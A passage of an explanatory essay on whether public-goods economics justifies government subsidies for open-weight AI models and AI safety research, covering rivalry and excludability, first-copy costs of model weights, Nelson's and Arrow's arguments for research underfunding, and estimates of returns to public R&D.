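# The public-goods case for subsidising open AI models and AI safety research

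## Public goods, information goods and model weights: the basic terms

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less of it for others, and that nobody can withhold from people who have not paid. Street lighting and national defence are the standard examples. Much scientific knowledge nearly fits this definition, so economists have long argued that private companies will do too little basic research and that governments should pay for some of it. The same argument now appears in debates about artificial intelligence. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues describe two versions in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. In one, the public good is AI technology itself, which the whole world could share. In the other, it is the safety of AI systems, which companies and countries may undersupply because everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped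 to pay.

Whether something is a public good in the economist's sense does not depend on who provides it. The textbook chapter OpenStax's *Public Goods* points out that taxes pay for many things that are not public goods, and private companies provide some things that are. A radio programme that anyone with a receiver can pick up is a public good whether a ministry or a business transmits it.

### Rivalry and excludability

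Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for everyone else, and non-rival if it does not. A good is excludable if the owner can stop people who do not pay from using it. Combining the two properties gives four categories:

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a hamburger | Common good: fish in the open ocean |
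| **Non-rival** | Club good: a toll bridge with little traffic | Public good: street lighting |

A hamburger, an example from the *Classification Table for Types of Goods* in EconPort's online economics handbook, is rival because one person eating it leaves none for anyone else, and excludable because the restaurant can withhold it until you pay. Ocean fish are also rival, since every cod one trawler lands leaves one fewer for other boats, but nobody can easily keep a trawler away. The owner of a toll bridge can turn drivers back at the gate, but when the bridge is quiet, one more car costs the owner nothing and delays no one. A street lamp lights the pavement for every passer-by, and there is no practical way to switch it off only for people who haven't contributed.

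Goods can move between these categories. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a chapter of a free online textbook, gives several examples. Ocean fish were effectively non-rival for most of human history, until fleets grew large enough to catch them faster than they could breed. A bridge or a road becomes partly rival at rush hour. Early radio stations could not prevent anyone from listening, but later technology allowed broadcasters to restrict programmes to paying customers. Law can also make goods excludable. A patent does this for an invention for a number of years, even when any competent engineer could copy it.

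Economists do not fully agree on what "public good" should mean. CORE Econ requires only non-rivalry, so it calls the toll bridge an "excludable public good". Blomquist and colleagues require both non-rivalry and non-excludability, a definition that is more common and more useful for AI. Under the looser definition, a model that a company keeps on its own servers and rents out by the month might count as a public good. Calling it one would obscure the most disputed question, which is whether the company can charge enough to cover its costs without help.

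### Fixed cost and marginal cost

A fixed cost stays the same however many people use the product. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit or user. A bakery's oven is a fixed cost, while the flour for an extra loaf is part of the marginal cost.

Information goods are products made of information, such as novels, films and software. They have an extreme version of this cost structure, with almost all of the expense coming before the first copy exists. Publishers call these expenses "first-copy costs". The National Academies' *Information Economics* explains the term using a book, whose research, drafting and manuscript preparation cost the same whether ten people read it or ten million. Printing and shipping used to add a real cost for each further copy, but sending a document or song over the internet costs well below a cent, so sellers seldom bill for each transmission.

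This creates a pricing problem, which CORE Econ works through with an imaginary radio programme. If potential listeners are ranked from most to least keen, listener number *N* would pay 15 − 0.0015*N* dollars, so the 4,000th would pay $9 and the 10,000th would pay nothing. The total that the first 10,000 listeners would be willing to pay is $75,000, which is the programme's total value. The programme costs $40,000 to make and broadcast, so it is worth having, with benefits exceeding costs by $35,000.

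An extra listener costs the broadcaster nothing, so any price above zero needlessly turns away people who would have enjoyed the programme. But at a price of zero, the broadcaster loses the full $40,000 cost of the programme. If it can exclude people who do not pay, the price that brings in the most money is $7.50, at which 5,000 people listen and revenue is $37,500. That is $2,500 less than the programme costs, so no single price covers the cost. A private broadcaster will therefore not make the programme unless it finds another source of income, such as advertising.

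If the programme instead costs $30,000 to produce, a private company will make it, because charging $7.50 yields a profit of $7,500. But half of the 10,000 people who would have liked to listen now go without, and the enjoyment they miss is worth $18,750. The ability to exclude people who don't pay can therefore get an information good produced, depending on the production cost and what people will pay, but it always leaves out some people whom the producer could have served at no extra cost.

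The National Academies distinguish the cost of making and delivering information from the cost of consuming it, which is the cost of the equipment a user needs, such as a television or a computer with a connection. The user decides whether to bear the cost of consumption, which ranges from nothing for a printed newspaper to a large amount for a large AI model.

### What model weights are

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the developer trains the network by feeding it examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the result. The weights come from a very large number of these small corrections rather than being written by hand, and together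 they contain what the model has learned.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, for example by rewarding it for correct solutions to mathematics problems. The result is one or more files of numbers, which are cheap to copy. The cost of training is therefore the model's first-copy cost, which the developer pays before the first customer arrives and which does not grow with the number of users.

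Engineers call running a trained model inference. A user submits a question, and the computer passes it through the layers of the network, using the finished weights, to produce an answer. This does not change the weights, and a thousand people with their own copies can use them at the same time. However, every answer takes fresh computing, which is rival because a chip fully occupied with one person's request is not free for another's. The amount of computing depends on the model and the question. Many recent models work through a problem in long intermediate steps before replying, and Bengio and colleagues note that this improves performance on hard problems but uses more computing each time. Running a model therefore adds a cost with every answer, whereas the cost of training it is incurred once, however many answers it gives.

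A model is also only part of a finished product. GPT-5, for example, is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. Someone who obtains a set of weights has the model but must build or find the rest of the product.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers use the model through an app or an interface that other software can call. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is a closed model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has been open-weight since November 4, 2026.

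Both of these are, or nearly are, frontier models, meaning the most capable models in existence at the time. Raschka (2026) compared them in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that combines several tests. On December 3, 2026, Fable 5.2 led the closed models with a score of 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The comparison covers only publicly available models, and Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached these levels earlier with private ones.

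Fully open models come with more than their weights. Apertus, which the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* page describes as a collaboration between the technical universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the supercomputing centre CSCS, is probably the clearest current case. According to the technical report *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers released the final weights, intermediate versions saved during training, the training and testing software, and all of the datasets. An outsider can trace how the model was made and, with enough computing power, train it again. Someone with only the weights can run and adapt a model but can't check what it was trained on.

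Companies and journalists often call open-weight models "open source", a software term that traditionally implies releasing much more than the weights. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that critics use the term "open-washing" when a developer gains the reputation or legal advantages of openness without releasing enough to justify the label. The number of models that qualify as open source depends on how strict the test is. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of the documentation of 41 models, classed 27 as open-weight and 14 as open source or reproducible. For the second label, it accepted substantial access to training code and to data, or to information that would help outsiders reproduce the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applied a stricter test to sixteen notable releases and found that none gave the full account of training data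 required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

Models that are free to download can still come with conditions. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build a fully open model family, sorts the licences into two groups. Permissive licences let people use, modify and resell a model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Custom licences add other terms. Kimi K3's, for instance, requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million, and other licences forbid certain uses. Few of these terms have come before a court, so it is hard to know how much they restrain anyone.

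A closed model's weights belong with the toll bridge in the table, because they are non-rival and the owner controls access to them. Publishing the weights moves them most of the way towards the street lamp. A licence may still bind large companies with lawyers and reputations, but it does little to stop a person who ignores it. Publication is also permanent. Bengio and colleagues explain that a hosting site can delete its copy of the weights, which deters casual users, but the copies people have already downloaded remain.

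### What AI safety research covers

AI safety research is research on preventing harm from AI systems, whether the harm comes from deliberate misuse or from a malfunction.

Alignment research tries to make models act as people intend. One well-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's answers, and the developer uses those judgements as a reward signal in further training, so that the model gives more answers of the kind people approved.

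Evaluation measures what a model can do and how it might fail. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give the same task to two groups of people, one with access to an AI model and the other with only the internet, and compare how well they do. If the task resembles a step in making a biological weapon, the difference between the groups measures the danger the model adds. Evaluations of this kind affect what companies do. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

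Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to find out why it produces a particular output. A researcher might show an image-recognition network thousands of pictures and record which pictures activate each unit. The results might show that the early layers detect edges and simple shapes, and that the deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Doing the same for a large language model is much harder, and Bengio and colleagues found little use of interpretability in commercial products.

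The field also includes filters that block dangerous requests, limits on what an AI system can do on a computer without permission, and protection of weights against theft. Its boundaries are unclear. Human feedback makes a model safer but also more pleasant to use, which helps to sell it, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety work may also advance the general abilities of AI. Every developer can use a published method, but a company may never share a test that it runs on its own unreleased model.

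A government that accepts the public-goods argument for science could extend it to AI by paying for open models, whose weights anyone may download, or for safety research, which aims to make AI systems less dangerous.

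## Why markets underfund basic research

The idea that private investors will not pay for enough science is much older than modern economics. The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, traces it to Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1605 that applied science depends on pure science but that no individual can collect the full benefits of pure science. Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research in the Second World War, drew on Bacon in 1945 when he urged the federal government to keep funding science in peacetime. The economic version of the argument comes from two later papers. Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) addressed basic research, and Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) extended the argument to inventions of every kind.

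### Nelson's argument from unpredictable results

Basic research is done to understand something more fully, without a particular application in view, while applied research is done to meet a specific need. Nelson treated them as the two ends of a continuous scale. His argument depends on the fact that results become harder to predict towards the basic end.

He began with a company deciding whether to develop an invention. It will go ahead if it expects the revenue to exceed the cost, and the cost is lower when more science already exists, because an inventor who knows more wastes less time on dead ends. Albuquerque (2008), in *Apresentação*, an introduction to a Brazilian reprint of the paper, points out that an invention many people would buy can still be a bad investment until somebody adds to the underlying science. If the company knows which piece of knowledge is missing and can get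 it cheaply, it will pay for the applied research itself. But a company that funds basic research doesn't know what it will find, or whether the finding will be useful to its business.

Nelson used Louis Pasteur's work on chicken cholera to illustrate why basic research should have loose goals. Pasteur accidentally gave some birds a weakened culture, and they fell ill but recovered. To avoid wasting them, he later gave the same birds a fresh culture that should have killed them, but they stayed healthy. He then set aside his original plan to investigate why. A researcher with a fixed goal might have thrown the birds away. But loose goals also mean that the benefits of research may go to people far removed from whoever paid for it.

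*Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) quotes Nelson's observation that successful basic research projects "very often have practical value in many fields." A company usually profits only in the fields where it does business. Nelson therefore expected companies with many different products to fund the most basic research, since they are more likely to have a use for an unexpected finding. The chemical company Du Pont let Wallace Carothers study long-chain molecules without a practical goal, and his work led to nylon. Du Pont thought any breakthrough in that area of chemistry would probably be worth something to it, while a company that made only paint would have had less reason to fund the research.

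Nelson treated the fact that companies do basic research as evidence for spending more public money on it. If companies expand their basic research until the last dollar earns them exactly one dollar, that dollar is worth more than a dollar to society because it also benefits other people, so further spending would be worthwhile. This assumes that public research is as good as private research and costs no more. Nelson admitted that the argument is not airtight, because basic research is not a uniform commodity.

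*Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Research Council study of American government support for computing, explains that economists expect companies to do some basic research, but less than they would if they could collect all the benefits. Examples of companies that fund basic research therefore do not contradict the claim that markets underfund it.

### Arrow's three causes

Arrow argued that a market economy invests too little in research because research is risky, its producer captures only part of the value, and its results have increasing returns in use.

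Companies can't get much insurance against failed research, so they have to weigh a project's risk as well as its average return. A laboratory insured against failure would have less reason to succeed, just as the owner of a building insured for more than it is worth has a reason to burn it down. Insurers offer little cover because they can't easily tell bad luck from poor effort. Selling shares spreads the risk among investors, but then the managers no longer receive the full reward for good decisions. Arrow thought that a large corporation running many small projects could act as its own insurer, though only imperfectly.

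Limited capture arises because anyone who buys a piece of information can reproduce it at almost no cost and compete with the seller. Patents help, but Arrow doubted that any law could give anyone full ownership of information, because using it in a product reveals part of it and employees take what they know to their next job. He imagined tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason benefits from the tests. An inventor who reads the results and decides to examine related metals also benefits, as do that inventor's customers. A patent system that charged each of them the right amount would be impossibly complicated.

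Arrow used "increasing returns in use" to mean that a discovery, like the radio programme in the previous section, costs the same to make whether one factory or a hundred will use it.

Arrow also described a paradox that affects buyers. Suppose an engineer offers to sell a factory owner a secret method of halving a furnace's fuel use. The owner can't tell what the method is worth without knowing how it works, but once the engineer explains it, the owner has it for nothing. If the engineer doesn't explain it, the owner has to guess its value, perhaps from the average value of similar methods in the past, and so may turn down an excellent one. The National Research Council adds that the owner gains something even if the talks fail, because knowing that a reputable engineer has solved a problem helps in solving it. With a secure property right, the engineer could explain everything and still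 charge for the method's use, so the paradox matters most where property rights are weak.

Markets are especially likely to underfund basic research because people use its results mainly to do more research. Tracing a finding's influence on later discoveries is harder than counting the products that contain it, and buyers are likely to underestimate such a speculative benefit. A company could profit from a finding by keeping it from others, but that would slow research as a whole. Early in a field, nobody knows which approach will work, so it makes sense to try many and drop the weak ones as results arrive, which requires each team to see what the others have found.

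### The conflict between use and incentive

Research therefore poses the same dilemma as the radio programme. Free use gets the most out of a finding but gives nobody a reason to produce it. Ownership provides a reason but leads to underuse, and Arrow observed that the more an inventor earns from property rights, the greater the underuse.

He also showed that even a perfectly enforceable right leaves too little incentive. In a simple example, competing firms make and sell a product for $16 a unit. Buyers take 20 − *P* units at price *P*, so they buy four. One invention would cut the cost per unit to $14, and another would cut it to $4.

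An inventor who licenses the smaller improvement can charge a royalty of at most $2 a unit, because the firms would otherwise keep using the old method. The price stays at $16 and the inventor earns $8. With the larger improvement, the most profitable royalty is $8 a unit. The price falls to $12, buyers take eight units and the inventor earns $64. In both cases, society would gain more if the product sold at its new production cost.

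| | Cost falls to $14 | Cost falls to $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to society if the product sells at its new cost | $10 | $120 |
| Earnings of an inventor who licenses to competing firms | $8 | $64 |
| Extra profit if a monopolist makes the invention | $5 | $60 |

The licensing inventor collects 80% of the possible benefit from the small improvement but only 53% from the large one. Arrow tentatively concluded that markets are biased against major inventions. The monopolist gains less than the outside inventor in both cases because its new profit replaces the $4 it was already making with the old method. Nelson viewed monopolists more favourably, arguing that a company with a secure position can hold on to a finding until it becomes useful. Arrow accepted that monopolists might capture more of an invention's value, but said that any such advantage has to outweigh their weaker incentive to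 invent.

In 1959 Nelson assumed that nobody could patent the results of basic research. He corrected this in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), writing that a good deal of science has turned out to be patentable because the line between natural and man-made things is blurred. One American patent covers an antibody that recognises a natural substance on the surface of stem cells, and also claims "other antibodies" that do the same, which in effect gives the holder control over the substance itself. Such patents increase what a company can earn from a finding, but they also let it decide who may do further research. Nelson thought this harmful because fields advance fastest when many people try competing ideas. Patents on basic findings therefore replace one side of Arrow's dilemma, weak incentives to invest in research, with the other, restricted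 use of its results.

Universities get round part of the dilemma by rewarding disclosure with credit instead of money. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) describe science as a system in which credit goes to whoever announces a finding first. Scientists who want the credit have to publish, and other people can then use the result without paying. But someone still has to fund the laboratories, without expecting to recover the money from the users.

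### How much value must a funder capture?

To decide whether a hamburger is worth making, it is enough to compare its cost with what one customer would pay. For a good that many people use at once, economists apply a rule that Paul Samuelson set out in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). Add up what one more unit is worth to each user, and produce it as long as the total at least covers its cost:

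MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ ≥ MC

MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first user, and so on up to the last of *n* users, while MC is the marginal cost. For research, the marginal unit is another project or another year of work, not another copy of the finding, which costs almost nothing.

Suppose a study of corrosion would cost $10 million and would show thirty factories how to save $1 million each. By Samuelson's rule the benefits add up to $30 million, so the study is well worth doing. But the company thinking of funding it owns only six of the factories, and it can't make the other owners pay. Writing *C* for the cost, *V* for the value to society and *a* for the share of that value the funder captures, the two decisions are:

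- The research is worth doing if *V* ≥ *C*.
- A company will fund it only if *a* × *V* ≥ *C*.

Suppose a research project costs a company *C* = 10 and is worth *V* = 30 to society, and the company captures a share *a* = 0.2 of that value. The company would gain 0.2 × 30 = 6 from spending 10, so it declines, and society loses a net benefit of 20. A subsidy of 4 would cut the company's cost to 6, so it would break even.

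Without a subsidy, the funder would need to capture at least *C*/*V* of the value, here a third, which means owning ten factories. Several owners with ten factories between them could also share the cost, which is why Nelson suggested joint industry laboratories. But each owner would be better off staying out and reading the results, so the arrangement may never start.

The formula also shows that a small share of the benefits can be enough. Knowledge Problem's *Should the Government Fund Scientific Research?*, a post on an economics blog, objects to the common belief that markets always undersupply anything resembling a public good. A party that captures enough of the benefits to cover its costs will go ahead even if others benefit for free. If the corrosion study had been worth 60 instead of 30, the company would have captured 12 and funded it, leaving 48 for everyone else. The objection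 is right about a single project of a fixed size, but companies also decide how much research to do. They stop when spending another dollar would earn them less than a dollar, even if it would bring large benefits to other people.

Markets can underfund basic research even when private research budgets are large. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much*, puts private research and development in the United States at $463 billion a year, against $138 billion of public money. Much of the private money goes to developing products for sale, and companies capture far more of the value of a product than of a general finding.

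National governments face a similar calculation. If twenty-two of the thirty factories were abroad, the study would be worth only 8 to the country paying for it, and a government that counted only domestic benefits would also decline to fund it. Each country then has a reason to wait for another to do the research.

### Can companies do too much research?

Companies can also do too much research. The National Research Council describes three ways this happens, one of which is business stealing. A company may redesign a whole product to add a minor feature because the feature will win customers from a rival. If the new version is worth 3 to society and takes 9 in profit from the rival, the company gains 12, four times the value it creates, and so is willing to spend 10 on it.

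The council also describes common pools, in which many companies chase the same large prize, such as the next best-selling drug, and each ignores how its entry lowers the others' chances. Races are a related problem, because reaching the patent office a week earlier can be worth a fortune to a company but lets consumers use the invention only a week sooner. Racing companies spend extra money on speed and duplicate each other's work.

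These effects are real, but a 1996 analysis by Jones and Williams, cited by the council, found that the benefits companies fail to capture usually outweigh them, which leads to underinvestment. The exceptions are cases where extra money produces little new knowledge and interest rates are so high that benefits to future generations count for little. The council took this as support for public funding in general and as a reason to be careful about which research receives it.

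Akcigit and colleagues found that companies spent too little on basic research and too much on applied research. They fitted a model of competing firms and public laboratories to data on French companies' research spending, ownership and patents from 2000 to 2006. In the model, companies did not take into account 68% of the benefits that basic research in one industry brought to others. The total amount of research was close to ideal, so the main problem was the mix of basic and applied research. A uniform subsidy did little good because it also encouraged applied research, which was already excessive. The best policy covered 49% of the cost of basic research and 11% of the cost of applied research.

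Companies would have a reason to relabel applied projects as basic ones, but in the model the policy was still worthwhile as long as they misclassified less than about half of their research. These figures depend on the model's structure. When the researchers removed basic research from it, the best policy was to discourage research. Subsidies need to go to the kinds of research whose benefits companies fail to capture, so a general finding that "research has spillovers" is a poor guide to allocating them.

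### The skill needed to use knowledge

Using knowledge that somebody else has produced is harder than Arrow's argument makes it seem. A company without chemists, for example, can't do much with a chemistry journal. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. This ability depends largely on what the firm already knows.

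In the standard account, spillovers discourage research because rivals share the benefits. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that spillovers can also encourage it, because companies that do their own research are better able to learn from others, and this ability is worth more when there is more to learn. In their statistical tests on American companies, spillovers had a positive effect in two groups of industries. This suggested that the encouragement may sometimes be the stronger effect, though they cautioned that they had not tested their theory directly.

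Nathan Rosenberg reached a similar view in *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* According to AcaWiki's summary, taking part in a research community may be the best way for a company to keep up with it. Rosenberg added that where the government is the main buyer, basic research can also show it that a company is competent.

Some critics conclude that science was never a public good. Terence Kealey, a biochemist who opposes state funding, calls it an "invisible college good" in *Public Science—Public Good?* (Moriarty and Kealey, 2010), an exchange with a physicist. In his view, the benefits go to researchers, who have the training to use them. Fuller (2020), in *If Science Is a Public Good, Why Do Scientists Own It?*, classes science as a club good, like a toll bridge, and argues that it becomes a public good only if somebody makes it one.

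The National Research Council answered part of this objection well. Teaching someone calculus is expensive, but that person can then use calculus for life without leaving less of it for others. Training is a fixed cost of access, and the knowledge remains non-rival. Still, the critics are right that non-payers may be unable to use a published finding, at least for a while. Much of what researchers know is not in their papers. The council mentions the procedures for growing particular cells or building a new kind of laser, which spread mainly when people visit each other's laboratories or change jobs. A company with skilled staff can therefore keep a lead after publication, and the share of the benefit it captures is larger than Arrow's account implies, by an amount that varies from one finding to another.

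Callon, a French sociologist, accepts that knowledge lacks the natural properties economists attribute to public goods. He still defends public funding, arguing that science is a public good because it is a source of diversity and flexibility. Arrow similarly wanted many approaches early in a field, when nobody can yet tell which is best. What a government should fund depends on whether it wants this diversity or wants findings that others can copy cheaply. For cheap copying it can pay for almost any useful finding and publish it, but for diversity it has to look for lines of research that companies are neglecting.

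### Whether governments choose well

Even if markets do too little research, governments may not do better. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard argued against state planning of science in *Science, Technology, and Government* (1959), after the Soviet launch of Sputnik had made central control look attractive. In the 1990s Kealey argued in a book that science would do better without government support. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review of that book in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that he considers governments almost always incompetent and often venal.

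Arrow saw two difficulties with government funding of research. A government can't calculate the right amount of research in advance, and he thought the best it could probably do was compare past returns on research with returns elsewhere. It also has to make researchers work efficiently while paying their costs regardless of the outcome. Charles Hitch, who commented on Arrow's paper, gave an example from military aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes with their own money, the Army Air Corps flew them against each other, and the winner received a production contract. By around 1960 the Air Force was choosing between drawings and paying nearly all the costs. Companies promised too much, the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic promises, and the winner then had no competitor. Hitch wanted contracts under which companies would share the risk. He did not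 recommend a return to privately funded prototypes, because a new aircraft or missile could cost up to $2 billion to develop, more than any company could risk.

Supporters of public research also disagree with each other. Atkinson (2026) told a US Senate committee that the system Bush shaped, in which scientists choose their own basic research topics, should end because it no longer suits an age of technological competition with China.

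Companies still spend less on research than it is worth, but a fair comparison is between real markets and real governments, including the faults of both. Nelson came to think that his early work had relied too heavily on market failure, because pointing out that one institution performs badly does not explain why another would perform well. His better argument for universities was that they, unlike companies, are used to publishing their findings.

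### Four conditions for a subsidy

The argument and the objections to it imply that a subsidy for research, or for any other information good, is justified only if four conditions hold.

1. Copying is cheap and use is non-rival. Only then does free distribution make the best use of the product. If each use has a significant cost, a price is helpful, because it discourages uses that are worth less than they cost. A government that makes such a product free has to keep paying every time someone uses it.

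2. The producer captures too little of the value to cover the cost, so that *a* × *V* < *C*. The existence of spillovers does not establish this. Patents, secrecy, a wide range of products and a skilled staff can each raise the captured share until no subsidy is needed.

3. The benefits to other people exceed the harms to them, by at least the amount of the subsidy. Nelson and Arrow could mostly ignore harms, since they had nylon and heat-resistant metals in mind. In the corrosion example, other factories gain 24. If the new process also polluted a river and caused damage of 22, the net benefit to others would be 2, which is less than the subsidy of 4. The company would be exactly as short of money as before, but the study would no longer be worth doing.

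4. The subsidy has additionality, meaning that it brings about something that would not have happened without it. When the corrosion study is worth 60, the company pays for it anyway, and a grant of 4 only adds to its profits. Even where no company would pay, a university, a charity or another government might.

There is a long-running dispute about the additionality of public research funding, meaning whether it adds to the research that would happen anyway. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) quotes the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as saying that government-developed technology "crowds out private-sector investment". ITIF, a technology policy think tank, replies that public findings make companies' own research more productive, which encourages them to do more of it. Akcigit and colleagues found the same relationship in their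 model. But even if public funding increases private research on average, a particular grant may not. To judge whether it does, an official needs to know what the recipient would have done without the money, and a company seeking a grant has an incentive to say it can't afford research it was already planning.

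## What public research funding has returned

The private return on research is what the organisation paying for it gains, and the social return is what everyone gains, including that organisation. Nelson and Arrow explained why the social return should be higher but did not measure the difference. In *Understanding the returns to R&D*, the consultancy Frontier Economics conservatively estimated from the best existing studies that social returns average about twice private returns. According to its figures for companies, cited by the British science ministry, DSIT, in *The value of public R&D* (2025), £100 of research brings the company that pays for it about £20 a year and the rest of the economy at least another £20. In the notation of the corrosion example, the company's share *a* is at most about half.

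Public research is harder to assess because a government laboratory has no sales, and its findings may reach industry years later in someone else's product. Economists therefore look for its effect on productivity, the output companies get from a given amount of labour and equipment.

### The return on all research

In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2020) imagined that the United States stopped all research for one year and then resumed with the same projects. The country would save a year's research spending, but every later rise in living standards would arrive a year late. This approach let them estimate the social return without tracing individual findings.

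American research spending, public and private, has usually been about 2.7% of national income, and income per person has grown by about 1.8% a year. If research causes that growth, then spending 2.7% of income once makes the country 1.8% richer in every later year. The return is 1.8 / 2.7, or 67% a year. The same reasoning gives a ratio of benefits to costs:

benefits / costs = (*g* / *r*) / (*x* / *y*)

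Here *g* is the growth rate, *x*/*y* is the share of income spent on research, and *r* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future money counts for less than money today. At a discount rate of 5%, each dollar spent on research yields about $13 of benefits.

The method usefully counts failed projects and duplicated work as costs. It also excludes gains from business stealing, since a sale that one company takes from another does not raise national income. Its main weakness is that it assumes formal research causes all the growth. If half came from other sources, such as workers getting better at their jobs with practice, the return would fall to 33%. Slow adoption of new technology would lower it further, while health gains and benefits to other countries, which American income figures mostly miss, would raise it. Jones and Summers made several such corrections and still found large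 returns. But their figure combines public and private research, so it doesn't show whether governments spend their share well.

### Isolating the effect of public money

Comparing research budgets with later productivity is not enough to show what the research returned, because governments sometimes change budgets for reasons that also affect productivity. In 2009, for example, Congress gave the National Institutes of Health more money in a recession stimulus package. A recovery afterwards would make the research look more productive than it was.

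In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) identified 257 large changes in research funding between 1947 and 2019 at five agencies: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They used budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspapers to work out why Congress had made each change. They excluded 46 that responded to short-term economic conditions and kept those with other motives, such as landing on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

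They then followed American productivity for fifteen years after each change, allowing for earlier trends. When nondefence funding rose, productivity did not measurably change for several years, then rose slowly. By the end of the period, it was about 0.2% higher for every 1% added to the government's research capital, which is the accumulated value of past research spending minus what has become obsolete. Part of this gain was indirect, because states and cities also built more schools, universities and roads. Excluding the contribution of that infrastructure, the gain was about 0.11%.

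The research capital averaged 6.6% of national income, so adding 1% to it costs 0.066% of income. That raises output by about 0.11%, so each dollar yields roughly $1.67 a year. Fieldhouse and Mertens put the return on nondefence research at 140 to 210%, depending on how they calculate it. An earlier draft of their paper, *The Returns to Government R&D*, gave a range of 150 to 300%. Their results for defence research were too imprecise to support any conclusion.

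If budgets rise when a field is promising, the estimate will exaggerate what research returns at other times. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, points out that the launch of Sputnik showed American politicians both that they were behind and that space research was likely to work. Fieldhouse and Mertens tried to correct for this by including share prices in innovative industries, which should rise early when a technology looks promising. They also got similar results when they repeated the analysis with all the budget changes, including those they had set aside. This gives some support to their reading of the history, but it doesn't answer the Sputnik objection. Clancy adds that seventy years of one country's history provides few observations.

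The leading British estimate comes from comparing industries. Frontier Economics, in *Returns to Public R&D* (2024), a study for DSIT, used data on 40 industries from 1998 to 2019. If public research helps companies, productivity should respond most in the industries that make most use of it. Frontier measured that use in three ways: how much research an industry did itself, how many of its firms said that information from the public sector mattered to their innovation, and how many worked with the public sector on innovation. The estimated annual return varied a great deal:

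| Years after the research | Using industry's own research | Using firms that value public information | Using firms that collaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 100% | 87% |
| 6 | 4% | 36% | 41% |
| 10 | 45% | 99% | 80% |

Frontier preferred the two survey measures at six years, which give about 40%. On that estimate, £100 million of public research adds £40 million a year to private-sector output from the sixth year onwards. Six years is a sensible choice because booms and recessions can distort the three-year results, and other changes in the economy can distort the ten-year ones. However, using the first column instead would give a six-year return indistinguishable from zero.

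Frontier Economics also warned that the 40% estimate may be too high because official statistics miss some private research. If the companies doing this uncounted research are also the ones that work with universities, some of the gains attributed to public research actually came from the companies' own work. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any private research that public research stimulates, as well as benefits to health and the environment.

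Revisions to the underlying data affect the estimates too. Many people had read earlier British studies, which used six broad industries, as showing a return of about 20%. When Frontier applied similar industry groups and years to revised national accounts, one of the old estimates rose from 41% to 193%. The British evidence that the return is positive is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how large it is.

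### Whether public research spreads further than private research

*Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (Dyèvre 2023) compares spillovers from public and private research in one dataset, which links companies on North American stock exchanges to their patents from 1950 to 2020. A company counts as exposed to a piece of research if it holds patents in the same technologies. But in a booming field, others file many new patents, and a company may also do well for reasons unrelated to their research.

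Dyèvre got round this by using the randomness in how American patents are examined. The patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners are more lenient than others, so the number of new patents in a company's field depends partly on which examiners other applicants get. Using only this variation, Dyèvre found that spillovers from publicly funded research raised companies' productivity two to three times as much as spillovers from private research. Smaller firms gained the most. But the companies in the data account for only about 26% of American employment, and the method misses findings that nobody patents, which include much of basic science.

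The difference probably comes from the kind of research governments fund. Dyèvre found that publicly funded patents were more than twice as likely as private ones to rely on scientific publications, and that they drew citations from inventors in a wider range of fields.

American defence research appears to have returned much less than nondefence research. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, report that 86% of defence research money from 1956 to 2020 went to development, such as building weapons, and only 3% to basic research. They estimate that defence research returned just under 10%. Given each type's share of spending, this figure reconciles a 67% return on all research with a 55% return on private research, taken from an earlier study, and their preferred figure of 171% for nondefence research. They describe the calculation as rough because the studies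 used different methods, but it gives a government little reason to expect a 171% return from funding a nearly finished product.

*The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that each extra dollar of American nondefence research capital leads companies to add about 20 cents of their own, compared with 85 cents for defence. Defence research draws in more private money but has a less visible effect on productivity, so additionality is not the same as social return.

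### Benefits that go abroad

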